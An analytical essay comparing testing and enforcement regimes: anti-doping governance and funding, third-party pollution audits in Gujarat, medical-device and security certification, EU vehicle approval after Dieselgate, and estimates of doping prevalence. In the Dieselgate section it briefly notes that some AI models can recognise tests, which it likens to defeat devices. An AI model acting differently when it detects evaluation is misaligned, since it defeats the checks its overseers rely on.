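The four questions have different answers for WADA, for a typical national agency and for the International Testing Agency (ITA):

| | WADA | National agency | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | Governments and the Olympic Movement, half each | Usually the government, sometimes with income from selling its services | Its clients, with support from its founding body |
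| Who appoints its leaders | A board split between governments and sport | A ministry or a board, depending on the country | A board that includes an IOC representative |
| Who selects the athletes | Other organisations, except in rare cases | The agency | The ITA, on its clients' behalf |
| Who decides cases | Other bodies, but WADA can appeal | A separate hearing panel | A separate hearing panel or CAS |

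WADA's equal split between governments and the Olympic Movement prevents either from controlling it alone, but WADA monitors organisations on both sides. Governments fund most NADOs, and the Olympic Movement includes the federations. Chiel Warners, a former member of WADA's athlete committee, argues in Play the Game's *ClearingSport advisors call on sports to engage in debate* (2025) that this model leaves out other important groups and has caused problems in decision-making.

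The ITA grew out of a call for independent testing at an Olympic summit in October 2015. Scandals in the federations have since strengthened the case for independent testing. In weightlifting, McLaren found that officials had covered up 40 positive tests and that more than $10 million was missing. An outside commission found that the president of biathlon's federation, who also sat on WADA's Foundation Board at the time, had protected Russian interests "in virtually everything".

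In November 2026 the ITA reported that it was running day-to-day anti-doping work for 89 federations and had delivered programmes at more than 1,000 events that year. When a federation has fully delegated a programme, its officials no longer choose which champions to test in it. But the Code does not require federations to use the ITA, and iNADO notes that some still run their testing and sport within the same structure.

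The ITA is less independent in its funding and appointments. It depends on federations continuing to hire it, and it first balanced its budget in 2024, while still receiving support from its founding body, according to the minutes of its June 2025 board meeting, published by the ITA (2026). The IOC has a representative on the ITA's board and hires it to test at the Olympics. Outsiders have some say in choosing its leaders. A panel appointed by WADA vetted the current chair, a former Swiss police commander, according to the ITA (2025). None of this is evidence that the ITA goes easy on its clients. It serves 89 federations and could probably withstand losing one, but losing the IOC would be much more serious.

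### Testing at the host's own Games

At a major event, the host country's anti-doping agency may know the athletes and venues best, but it has a reason to test visiting athletes harder than its own. In June 2026, a WADA working group on the independence of national anti-doping organizations (NADOs) recommended that an independent body take over the most sensitive work, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). The host's agency could still help with logistics, education and contact with the police.

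The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), whose country will host the 2028 Olympics, disagreed with the plan, as Frodyma (2026), in *WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events*, reported. WADA then consulted on a narrower draft, described in Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026), and adopted a narrower rule still:

| | Working group, June | Draft, July | Adopted, September |
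|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Major international events | Olympics, Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports | Olympics and Paralympics; optional for federations |
| Planning tests and selecting athletes | No role for the host's agency | No role | No role |
| Collecting samples | No role in some parts | Host's collectors do not test host's athletes | The same, unless this is not reasonably practicable |
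| Handling results | No role | No new limit reported | No new limit reported |

WADA's Executive Committee approved the rule unanimously on 10 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Olivier Niggli, WADA's director general, linked the narrower scope to concerns about cost and logistics, according to *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

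The rule probably changes less than it seems to. WADA's vice-president, Yang Yang, had said in June that the Olympics already used an independent process. The new rule makes much of that process compulsory, but federations can still decide whether to adopt it for their world championships, where a requirement might have made more difference. Even so, a powerful host will find it harder to negotiate its way out of the process now that much of it is compulsory.

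Six days before the vote, Sara Carter, the White House's drug policy director, asked the IOC's president to have the IOC's representatives vote against the amendments. Carter argued that they would raise costs and make the Los Angeles Games harder to organise and keep clean. She also complained that WADA had marked the amendments confidential and that the US had learned of them only as an observer at a European meeting, according to 马 and 王 (2026), in *WADA执委同意提高兴奋剂检查独立性 洛杉矶奥运会东道主检查权责受限*. WADA had consulted openly in July, so this complaint was presumably about the later text.

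Carter had to lobby the IOC because the US could not vote. Under WADA's statutes, a country that does not pay its dues loses its government seats on the Executive Committee and the Foundation Board, and the US lost its Executive Committee seat on 1 January 2025.

### The unpaid American dues

The US last paid its WADA dues for 2023. According to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), it withheld $3.6 million in 2024 under President Biden, then $3.8 million in 2025 and $4.0 million in 2026 under President Trump, a total of $11.4 million.

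The United States withheld its 2024 dues to WADA mainly because of how WADA handled the case of the 23 Chinese swimmers. American officials also object to how WADA dealt with Russia, and they were already threatening to withhold money in 2020. USADA's chief executive supported the decision, calling for "a strong and independent WADA" in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart*.

In February 2026 Congress wrote the protest into a spending law, which set aside $3.7 million for the dues but blocked payment until external anti-doping experts and independent auditors show that WADA's governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties". *US Tensions With WADA Continue Against an Olympic Backdrop* (2026), by the US law firm Steptoe, says the law stops payment permanently, but the clause it quotes would let payments resume after a satisfactory audit. Carter said the US would not be "bullied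 or manipulated into paying dues" before such an audit, according to eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*.

WADA replied that it already has enough audits. Its president, Witold Bańka, listed them at a press conference reported in AP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026), and said he knew of no other international organisation "with such strong auditing mechanisms".

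The American demand for an independent audit is reasonable, because WADA chose the prosecutor who reviewed its handling of the Chinese swimmers. But the law makes payment depend on what the auditors conclude, and the country that passed it has athletes who are subject to WADA's rules. If every large contributor did the same, WADA might hesitate to act against rich countries. It would be better if the contributors jointly chose someone to audit WADA regularly and paid their dues whatever the auditor found.

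Each side wants outside checks mainly on the other. The US wants independent auditors for WADA but opposed limits on its own agency at the Los Angeles Games. WADA pressed for those limits and rejected the audit.

WADA and the IOC have leverage of their own. When Utah won the 2034 Winter Games, the IOC insisted on a contract clause that lets it move the Games if the US does not fully respect WADA's authority. WADA has also considered a rule that would bar government officials from major events if their government withholds its dues. Pells (2026) reported in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials* that WADA said such a rule would not cover the Los Angeles or Utah Games, although the draft he obtained contained no such exception. WADA's Executive Committee put off a decision in March. The rule seems hard to enforce against a president attending an event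 in his own country.

### How much damage one contributor can do

The US normally provides about 6% of WADA's budget, more than any other country. Its bill for 2026 was nearly 2,900 times the $1,365 that Botswana and Benin each owed. Only 49% of African countries had paid their 2025 dues, according to an analysis Pells cites, but one large contributor's dues can matter more than those of dozens of small ones.

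Losing a government's dues can also cost WADA the matching money from the Olympic Movement. If it lost both for the US in 2026, the shortfall would be:

$3.96 million × 2 = $7.9 million

That is about 15% of WADA's forecast of roughly $52 million for the year. The matching rule was meant to keep the two sides equal, but it can double the effect of one government's refusal to pay.

In February 2026, WADA said it remained financially strong (The Sun Malaysia, *WADA unfazed as US withholds funding for second year*, 2026). By November, its risk and audit committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk (Carveth, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, 2026). The chief operating officer, Stuart Kemp, blamed missing payments from the US and Russia and told the board that WADA had already cut some of its 2026 research funding. Russia says it has tried to pay but that sanctions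 and banking restrictions have hindered payment.

WADA is under financial strain but not close to collapse. At the same meeting, the board approved a 2027 budget of $56.3 million, up 8.5%. Most of the increase comes from extra government funding and an agreed 3% annual rise in contributions from governments and the Olympic Movement. But WADA ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024 and has since left jobs unfilled and postponed or dropped projects.

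So far the US has got neither its audit nor a vote on the host-country rule. David Howman, who ran WADA from 2003 to 2016, is more worried about governments that are simply short of money. He told Play the Game that they may make anti-doping their lowest priority, and that the American withdrawal showed there was always a risk of it disappearing.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

It is hard to prove that testers favour whoever pays them, because one needs to know what an honest test would have found. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which required its more polluting plants to have regular environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could lose a customer.

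Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- Plants could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
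- Independent technicians went back to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

The old system produced largely fictional results. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit.

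Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than a change in their skill or character.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their emissions.

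This is strong evidence that testers' incentives can corrupt their results, but it does not show that central payment alone would fix the problem. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Without re-checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee might have made up the numbers instead of doing the tests.

Re-checking also works best when someone can repeat the measurement. A technician can take another reading at a chimney, and a laboratory can test the B sample, but nobody can use an instrument to check whether a panel judged an athlete's carelessness correctly. Plans to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would also depend on whether others could repeat the evaluators' tests.

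The experiment also relied on a regulator that could make plants accept auditors they had not chosen and could punish plants that polluted. The ITA's clients, by contrast, choose to hire it. A closer copy of the Gujarat system would require every federation to pay into a pool and accept whichever testing body it was given. WADA has something like a central pool, and the American dispute shows what can happen when no higher authority can make contributors pay.

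Even if random assignment is a good way to choose testers, it may not be a good way to choose whom they test. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a parallel experiment with the same regulator, in which the four researchers doubled the rate of plant inspections and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves, much as targeted drug tests can catch more dopers than random ones.

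## Sharing a test result without sharing the decision

An authority that receives another body's test result can treat it as evidence and make its own decision, or it can accept the other body's verdict. Anti-doping uses both approaches. A hearing panel treats a laboratory report as evidence, but other countries enforce the panel's ban without reopening the case.

Sharing evidence saves the cost of a second test. Sharing verdicts also saves the cost of a second decision, but it leaves everyone dependent on whoever made the first. Four regimes for testing products and businesses divide the work like this:

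| Regime | Writes the standard | Tests | Decides | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device audits | An international standards body, plus each country's own rules | Private auditors, whom the manufacturer chooses and pays | Each national regulator, for its own market | Each national regulator |
| Common Criteria (IT security) | The participating states together | Licensed laboratories | One state's certification body; the others accept its certificate up to a set level | No common penalty, but the issuer can withdraw a certificate |
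| Payment cards | A joint council of the card brands | Assessors the council has qualified, or the business itself | Each card brand | Each card brand, usually through the business's bank |
| EU vehicle approval | The EU | Testing firms, which the carmaker chooses and pays | One national authority, for the whole Union | National authorities and, since 2020, the European Commission |

### One audit for five regulators

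A company that sells heart monitors in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States has to satisfy five regulators that its factory is well run. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit can cover all five. The auditor checks the factory against ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices, and against the extra rules of each country where the company sells. The auditor then grades each failing from 1 to 5 and shares the report with the regulators.

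They then use it in different ways, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022):

- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections, but still carries out its own when it suspects a problem.
- Brazil can accept it instead of inspecting the factory before a high-risk device goes on sale. It won't do so for a manufacturer that failed its last Brazilian inspection until the manufacturer has passed a new one.
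- Japan can excuse a factory from a visit, unless the factory works with human or animal tissue.
- Australia treats the audit as part of the evidence for market approval.
- Canada requires the certificate that follows a successful audit before it will license any device above the lowest risk class.

Canada comes closest to accepting the auditor's verdict, because the auditor alone decides whether to issue the certificate. The FDA's *MDSAP Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports* describes a certificate as an attestation that the company meets the requirements, and the report as much of the objective evidence behind it. A regulator that sees only the certificate knows just that an auditor was satisfied, but one that also has the report can reach a different conclusion. If an auditor certifies a factory despite its poor handling of complaints, the FDA can read the report, conclude that the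 company is breaking US law and take action, even if the other four regulators do nothing.

The programme has the same weakness as the pollution audits in Gujarat, because the manufacturer picks and pays the auditor. A lenient auditor could mislead five regulators at once. To guard against this, the regulators jointly decide which organisations may audit, assess them every year and sit in on some of their audits. Sitting in is a weaker check than Gujarat's re-measurements, because the auditor knows a regulator is watching. The regulators can also audit a factory themselves.

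Each regulator still makes its own decision, so it gives up little authority by joining. The programme began as a pilot in 2014 and now has its five original members and seven affiliate members, including South Korea and Kenya, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The EU and the UK are observers.

### Certificates that count up to a point

Common Criteria is a shared method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national body issues a certificate that about 30 countries recognise. The seven evaluation levels indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is.

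The participating countries accept one another's certificates only up to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority. The exception is products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements that the countries have agreed on for one type of product. Under the previous arrangement, which dated from 2000, the limit was level 4. A German certificate at level 4 now counts abroad only as level 2, unless the countries have a closer agreement, as EU members do.

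Countries rarely narrow an agreement of this kind, but the reasoning is sound. At the higher levels, the result depends more on the evaluators' skill and how hard they try to break into the product, both of which are hard for outsiders to judge. A detailed profile specifies what every laboratory should examine, which makes the results easier to trust.

Even a certificate that everyone recognises shows only that the product met the stated requirements. A ministry choosing a firewall can still reject a certified one because it considers those requirements too weak or doesn't trust the manufacturer.

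### One security standard, several card brands

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The Council writes the security standard for businesses that handle card numbers and qualifies the assessors who check those businesses, but it does not punish anyone. Each brand enforces the standard itself, deciding which businesses need an outside assessment and when to impose a penalty. The brand normally charges the penalty to the business's bank, which passes it on under its contract with the business.

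A passing assessment does not bind card brands such as Visa, although a brand might reject it only after a breach. Heartland, an American payment processor, had passed its assessment before hackers stole more than 100 million card numbers from it in 2008. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and put it back after a new assessment. Visa had an interest in finding that Heartland had broken the standard, since people might otherwise have blamed the standard itself.

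Of the four regimes, payment card security divides work most like anti-doping, with one rulebook and several enforcers. But Visa and Mastercard can each penalize a shop that accepts both cards for the same breach, whereas an athlete serves one ban that every sport respects.

### Choosing the easiest authority

EU vehicle approval goes furthest in sharing decisions. Before selling a new model, a carmaker takes it to a national approval authority. The authority relies on tests by a testing firm it has designated, called a "technical service". If the authority approves the model, the carmaker can sell it in every member state.

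This makes the choice of authority valuable. Suppose that a flawed product has a 10% chance of approval at each authority, that the authorities judge independently and that the manufacturer may try three of them. The chance that at least one approves it is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

One approval would also open all three markets. If each authority decided only for its own market, the product would still have a 10% chance of entering any given market, but only a 0.1% chance of entering all three. With 27 authorities whose approvals were valid everywhere, the chance of getting at least one approval would rise to 94%.

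EU law does not let carmakers keep trying in this way, because they may apply for approval of a vehicle type in only one country. But they can still choose the country, and an informed choice can improve their odds more than repeated attempts would. If one authority approves 30% of flawed products and the other two approve none, the average is still 10%, but a manufacturer that knows which authority is more lenient has a 30% chance of getting a flawed product approved with a single application.

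The authorities also have a reason to be lenient. A strict authority loses fees when carmakers go elsewhere, and its country's air gets no cleaner, because cars approved by other countries still drive on its roads. In *The true scandal of Dieselgate is regulatory capture, T&E says*, the campaign group Transport & Environment accused national regulators of ignoring cheating to protect either their carmakers or their own business.

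A manufacturer can gain by choosing among authorities only if they differ. When they all rely on one test that cannot reveal a product's flaw, separate national decisions would not stop the product.

### Cars that recognised the test

The official European emissions test used to take 20 minutes and cover 11 kilometres, on rollers in a laboratory, at set speeds and temperatures. A car's computer could easily recognise this routine, for instance because the wheels were turning while the steering wheel stayed still. Volkswagen's software fully activated the exhaust controls when it detected a test and reduced them on the road. The law calls this a defeat device. (Some AI models can also recognise tests.)

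In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured far higher emissions from Volkswagens on the road than the laboratory tests allowed. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of breaking emissions rules, and Volkswagen admitted putting software that lowered emissions during tests in 11 million cars worldwide.

European officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported the gap in 2011, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019). It gives these figures for nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs:

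| Diesel cars | Legal limit in the laboratory | Average on the road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 standard, from 2011 | 180 mg/km | About 800 mg/km | 4.4 |
| Euro 6 standard, from 2015 | 80 mg/km | About 450 mg/km | 5.6 |

The EU more than halved its emissions limit, but actual emissions fell proportionally less, so vehicles exceeded the limit by a larger percentage than before. Some of this excess was legal, because the limit applied only in the laboratory and the law let manufacturers reduce the exhaust controls when necessary to protect the engine. Authorities could interpret that exception strictly or generously.

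A European Parliament inquiry found that vehicle approval authorities did only the minimum checks and never tested for defeat devices. Carmakers usually ran the tests in their own laboratories and could practise as often as they liked before the official test. The authorities and the testing firms also earned much of their income from these approvals.

After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, some countries were slow to act against manufacturers whose cars they had approved. In 2016, German investigators reported that the Fiat 500X reduced its exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. Italy had approved the car, so Germany had to ask Italy to deal with it, and the Italian authorities denied that there was a defeat device. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017.

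The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the UK for not penalising Volkswagen, and against three other countries that had no proper system of penalties. Luxembourg has no carmaker to protect, which suggests national loyalty was only part of the problem.

By February 2019, no member state had punished a manufacturer for breaking the vehicle approval rules, though some had used other laws. Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, one of its largest shareholders, while the Dutch consumer authority could fine it only €450,000. In the United States, the company paid a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and had to repair or scrap most of its diesel cars. Severe penalties were politically easier there because Volkswagen was a foreign company.

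If each country had made its own decision, Germany could have acted against the Fiat in its own market once the cheating came to light, instead of waiting for Italy. Separate decisions would probably not have stopped Volkswagen from getting approval in the first place, because every authority would have seen the same misleading laboratory result.

### What the Commission's powers have produced

Before the scandal, the Commission had concluded in a 2013 assessment that the EU should add checks on vehicles already on the market, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). The regulation, which has applied since September 2020, introduced these checks. It also allowed the Commission to test cars itself, order recalls, suspend or withdraw a national approval, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

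The Commission can fine a manufacturer only if no national authority has already done so, which means a small national fine could protect the manufacturer from a large one from the Commission. WADA, by contrast, can appeal when a national body imposes too short a ban.

The Commission's tests have found few violations. In 2023, no car failed the standard laboratory and road tests and one failed a durability test, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024). Some cars did emit a lot in certain conditions, including a diesel that turned off part of its exhaust control at high altitude. In every such case, the national authority had checked the manufacturer's justification and approved it in principle. One country's generous reading of the exception therefore still applies in all the others.

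New cars are much cleaner than they were, probably mainly because of a better test. The EU began requiring an emissions test on public roads before the Commission's new powers took effect. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed it by emitting no more than 168 mg/km of nitrogen oxides.

In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 5.5.2022* (2022), the European Commission set out how it would calculate and collect fines, but there appears to be no public record of it imposing one. When a German environmental group sent it evidence of possible defeat devices in older cars, the Commission passed the evidence to the national authorities responsible for approving them. Breton, then the commissioner in charge, wrote in *Reply Letter from Cssr Breton* (2021) that the Commission would ask the authorities what they had found and act if necessary.

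Supervision of those authorities also looks weak. Every member state had to report to the Commission by September 2025 on how it was applying the new rules. Teffer (2026), a journalist at Follow the Money, requested the reports and found that only three countries had sent one. Checks on carbon dioxide have had problems too. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found too little assurance that the figures manufacturers declared were correct.

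Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary* estimates that up to 19.1 million vehicles still on the road in Europe probably have defeat devices. That figure depends on a broad definition of a defeat device, which courts do not always accept. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën (Vimal, 2026, *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*).

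The Commission can also take a government to court, but slowly. In December 2016 it sued Germany over Mercedes cars whose air-conditioning used a refrigerant that EU rules no longer allowed. Almost two years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2018) found that Germany had not done enough to make the cars comply.

### Remedies and their costs

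The surest way to stop manufacturers from choosing a lenient authority is to let each country decide for itself, as the medical device regulators do. That works for five well-staffed regulators, but in the EU it would mean up to 27 decisions on every new car, many of them by small authorities with little expertise. Carmakers would have to wait for the slowest authority before they could sell everywhere. It would also defeat much of the purpose of a single market.

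Countries could instead accept only the verdicts they find easiest to trust, as they do under Common Criteria. Makers of products that need closer examination may then have to put them through a second evaluation abroad.

Regulators could also stop manufacturers from choosing and paying their testers. The evidence from Gujarat supports this, but the change would require a common fund and take income from testing firms. In the EU, carmakers still pay the technical services directly when they launch a new model, although governments must now fund some tests of cars already on sale, according to EUbusiness.

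Retesting products after approval may matter more than who runs the first test. American carmakers test their own models, which sounds worse than the European system, but the EPA repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others because of a particular risk, and it can impose heavy penalties. However, the portable equipment for a road test costs around €80,000, excluding staff and car hire, and laboratory tests are even more expensive.

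The EU's minimum for national checks is low. Each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, with at least five tests a year, and only a fifth of these tests have to measure exhaust emissions. The Netherlands registered 455,158 vehicles in 2016, so it would have had to test 11 and measure the emissions of three. The Commission's plan to test 40 to 50 models a year partly makes up for the low minimum.

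The best compromise is probably to keep a single approval but let a second body, with no income from approvals, retest the product and suspend the approval if it fails. This keeps most of the savings from a shared verdict but makes the verdict less final. The Commission now formally has that role, but it would be more convincing if it used its powers against an exception that a national authority had approved too generously, because exceptions are where lenient authorities now have the most discretion.

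Regulators can also make tests harder to recognise. The European road test varies the route and the traffic, and officials can test used cars by surprise. But it doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C, so manufacturers may still design cars to be clean only within its limits. A less predictable test is also less precise. The portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's, and the EU allowed for this by multiplying the limit for diesel cars by 1.43:

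80 × 1.43 = 114.4 mg/km

That limit did not apply to new models until 2020. The Commission had proposed a limit of 128 mg/km for the first years of the road test, but the legislative process raised it to 168 mg/km, more than twice the laboratory limit for the same car.

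## How to tell whether a layered regime works

Researchers could show that Europe's emissions test was failing by driving cars on the road and measuring their exhaust. But nobody can observe how many athletes dope, so anti-doping bodies mostly report what they can count.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with procedure | Whether enforcers follow the rules | An agency can file every form on time and still test the wrong athletes |
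| Number of tests | How much testing they do | Testing low-risk athletes raises the number easily |
| Share of positive samples | How often a test finds something | It depends on the quality of the testing as well as the amount of doping |
| Share of athletes who dope | How common doping is | Only estimates exist, and they vary widely |
| Public trust | Whether people believe the results | It can stay high during a cover-up and fall when the truth comes out |

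Only the share of athletes who dope directly measures whether the regime is reducing doping. But Lauritzen and Solheim, who both work for Norway's national anti-doping agency, write in *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (2024) that practitioners have traditionally judged programmes by the number of tests. Some bodies are moving away from this. Before the 2024 Olympics, the Athletics Integrity Unit said in *Unprecedented Levels of Testing in Athletics in Lead Up to Olympic Games* that its board would also use more qualitative criteria to assess national programmes.

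Trust in a sport can change even when the amount of doping doesn't. Carveth reports that the world marathon champion, Peres Jepchirchir, received a three-year ban in November 2026 after admitting to EPO use. One fan might conclude that testing works, and another that the sport is dirty.

### Clean sport or weak testing?

Laboratories reported adverse analytical findings in 0.80% of the 288,865 samples they analysed in 2023, up from 0.77% the year before, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. There were 2,301 positive results and 2,005 sanctions that year (SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases*).

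WADA's 2024 figures, published in December 2025, show large differences between countries. India's agency had 260 positives from 7,113 samples, or 3.7% (Dawn, *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year*, 2025). China had 43 from 24,214, or 0.2% (Srivastava, *India tops world body's doping numbers again*, 2025).

It is tempting to read these figures as a ranking of how much athletes dope. But leaving aside false positives, the positive rate is the share of samples that come from dopers multiplied by the chance that a test catches a doper. Two invented countries can therefore have the same rate for opposite reasons:

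Country A: 2% × 25% = 0.5%

Country B: 20% × 2.5% = 0.5%

If Country B has ten times as much doping as Country A but much worse tests, it may still report a lower rate of positive results. Concealment also lowers the rate, as it did when the Moscow laboratory reported positive samples as negative.

India's agency called its figures a "direct outcome" of more intensive testing, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *WADA Report 2024*. The agency collected 5,606 samples in 2023 and 7,113 in 2024. More testing can explain more positives, but not a high positive rate unless the agency also chose its targets better. China's low rate is just as ambiguous. Its agency reported 28 rule violations and 29,007 tests in 2025 (CHINADA (2026)), which could mean that Chinese athletes are clean or that the tests miss most of those who dope.

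The positive rate also depends on whether one counts tests or athletes, because testers return to the same athletes. The International Weightlifting Federation's programme produced seven positives in 2025 from 2,394 tests on 1,150 athletes (IWF, 2026), or 0.3% of tests but 0.6% of athletes. Lauritzen and Solheim recommend taking the number of athletes into account, since the aim is to find people who dope.

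### Asking athletes without exposing them

An athlete who dopes has good reason to lie in a survey, even an anonymous one. Researchers can reduce that incentive by adding chance to the answers, so that no single answer reveals whether an athlete doped. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of using this method at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha later that year. The surveys covered 2,167 athletes, about 93% of those approached.

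Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell on any later day, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and didn't know whose birthday the athlete had in mind, so they couldn't tell which question a "yes" referred to.

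They could still work out the share for the whole group. Let *y* be the share of all athletes who answer "yes", *p* the chance of getting the doping question and *h* the chance of a "yes" to the harmless one. Then:

share who dope = (*y* − (1 − *p*) × *h*) ÷ *p*

Here *p* was 0.671 and *h* was 0.5. Suppose that 457 out of 1,000 athletes say "yes". About 329 of the 1,000 will have answered the birthday question, and half of them, about 164.5, will have said "yes". That leaves 292.5 "yes" answers from the 671 who answered the doping question:

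(0.457 − 0.329 × 0.5) ÷ 0.671 ≈ 43.6%

The estimate for Daegu had a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%, and the estimate for Doha was 57.1%. Drug tests caught 2 of 440 athletes (0.5%) in Daegu and 24 of 670 (3.6%) in Doha.

Part of this gap isn't the laboratories' fault, because the survey covered a whole year, while a test can miss an athlete who stopped taking a drug in time. The gap was still embarrassing. WADA paid for the study, but publication took almost six years while WADA, the athletics federation and the researchers negotiated over who had the authority to release it.

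### How wrong could the survey be?

Dopers who lied would have made the estimates too low, but careless answers more likely made them too high. Athletes had to tap "yes" twice to reach the survey, and some may have kept tapping it without reading. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more of respondents, the estimates fell to 30–31% for Daegu and 45–49% for Doha, which they treat as lower bounds.

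*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey from the same two events. Andrea Petróczi had helped to write the 2018 paper and now chairs WADA's working group on doping prevalence. The second survey showed athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. It produced doping estimates of 21.2% for Daegu and 10.6% for Doha. The pattern of answers also suggested that nearly a third of the Daegu athletes had not followed the instructions.

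The effect of this on the first survey depends on how the careless athletes answered. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of athletes answer at random, a true share of 10% is estimated as 18%, and one of 40% as 42%. Random answers alone could raise 21.2% to 43.6% only if more than three-quarters of the athletes gave them.

Automatic "yes" answers have a far larger effect. If about 22% of athletes tapped "yes" regardless of the question, that would be enough to close the same gap. Petróczi and colleagues also note that many births in parts of Africa and Asia go unregistered, and that forms often give such people a birthday of 1 January. An athlete who thinks of someone with that birthday gets the harmless question and truthfully answers "yes", which has the same effect as careless tapping. Removing fast responders would not correct for this. It seems unlikely that a fifth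 of all the athletes chose such a person, but a smaller number could explain part of the gap.

The second survey has a serious problem of its own. At Doha it also asked about vitamins and other supplements, and its estimate of their use was 8.6%. The first survey's estimate was 70.1%, and other research suggests that around 70% of elite athletes take supplements. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. With a model that allows for undercounting, the same answers give doping estimates of at least 36.7% for Daegu and 39.9% for Doha.

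A third method needs no answers from athletes. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, used blood samples from everyone who competed at Daegu and at the 2013 championships in Moscow. They compared the distribution of the athletes' blood scores with those of two simulated groups, one clean and one taking low doses of EPO. The distribution for endurance athletes at Daegu lay 18% of the way from the clean group's to the doped group's, so the study estimated that 18% of them were blood doping. Altitude training also changes the blood, and nobody at Daegu recorded who had done it, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how many had.

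The estimates for this one event were therefore:

| Method at Daegu, 2011 | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | Substances detectable at the event | 0.5% |
| Blood profiles | Blood doping by endurance athletes | 18% |
| Counting true statements | Any doping in the past year | 21.2% |
| Harmless-question survey, without the fastest answers | Any doping in the past year | 30–31% |
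| Harmless-question survey, all answers | Any doping in the past year | 43.6% |

The often-quoted 43.6% is probably too high. But even the low end of the confidence interval around the 21.2% estimate, 9.7%, is about 20 times the share of positive tests. Careless tapping would not easily explain a gap that large.

### Newer estimates

More recent studies mostly give lower figures, although they cover different athletes. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports on an anonymous online survey from 2020 that directly asked 1,398 elite American athletes about doping. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something banned in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common was cannabis in competition, at 4.2%. Only 2.9% reported using anything from the categories that include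 typical doping drugs and methods. The US agency sanctioned 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested in 2021, or about 1%. Direct questions give a doper less protection than the birthday method, so the survey may well understate doping.

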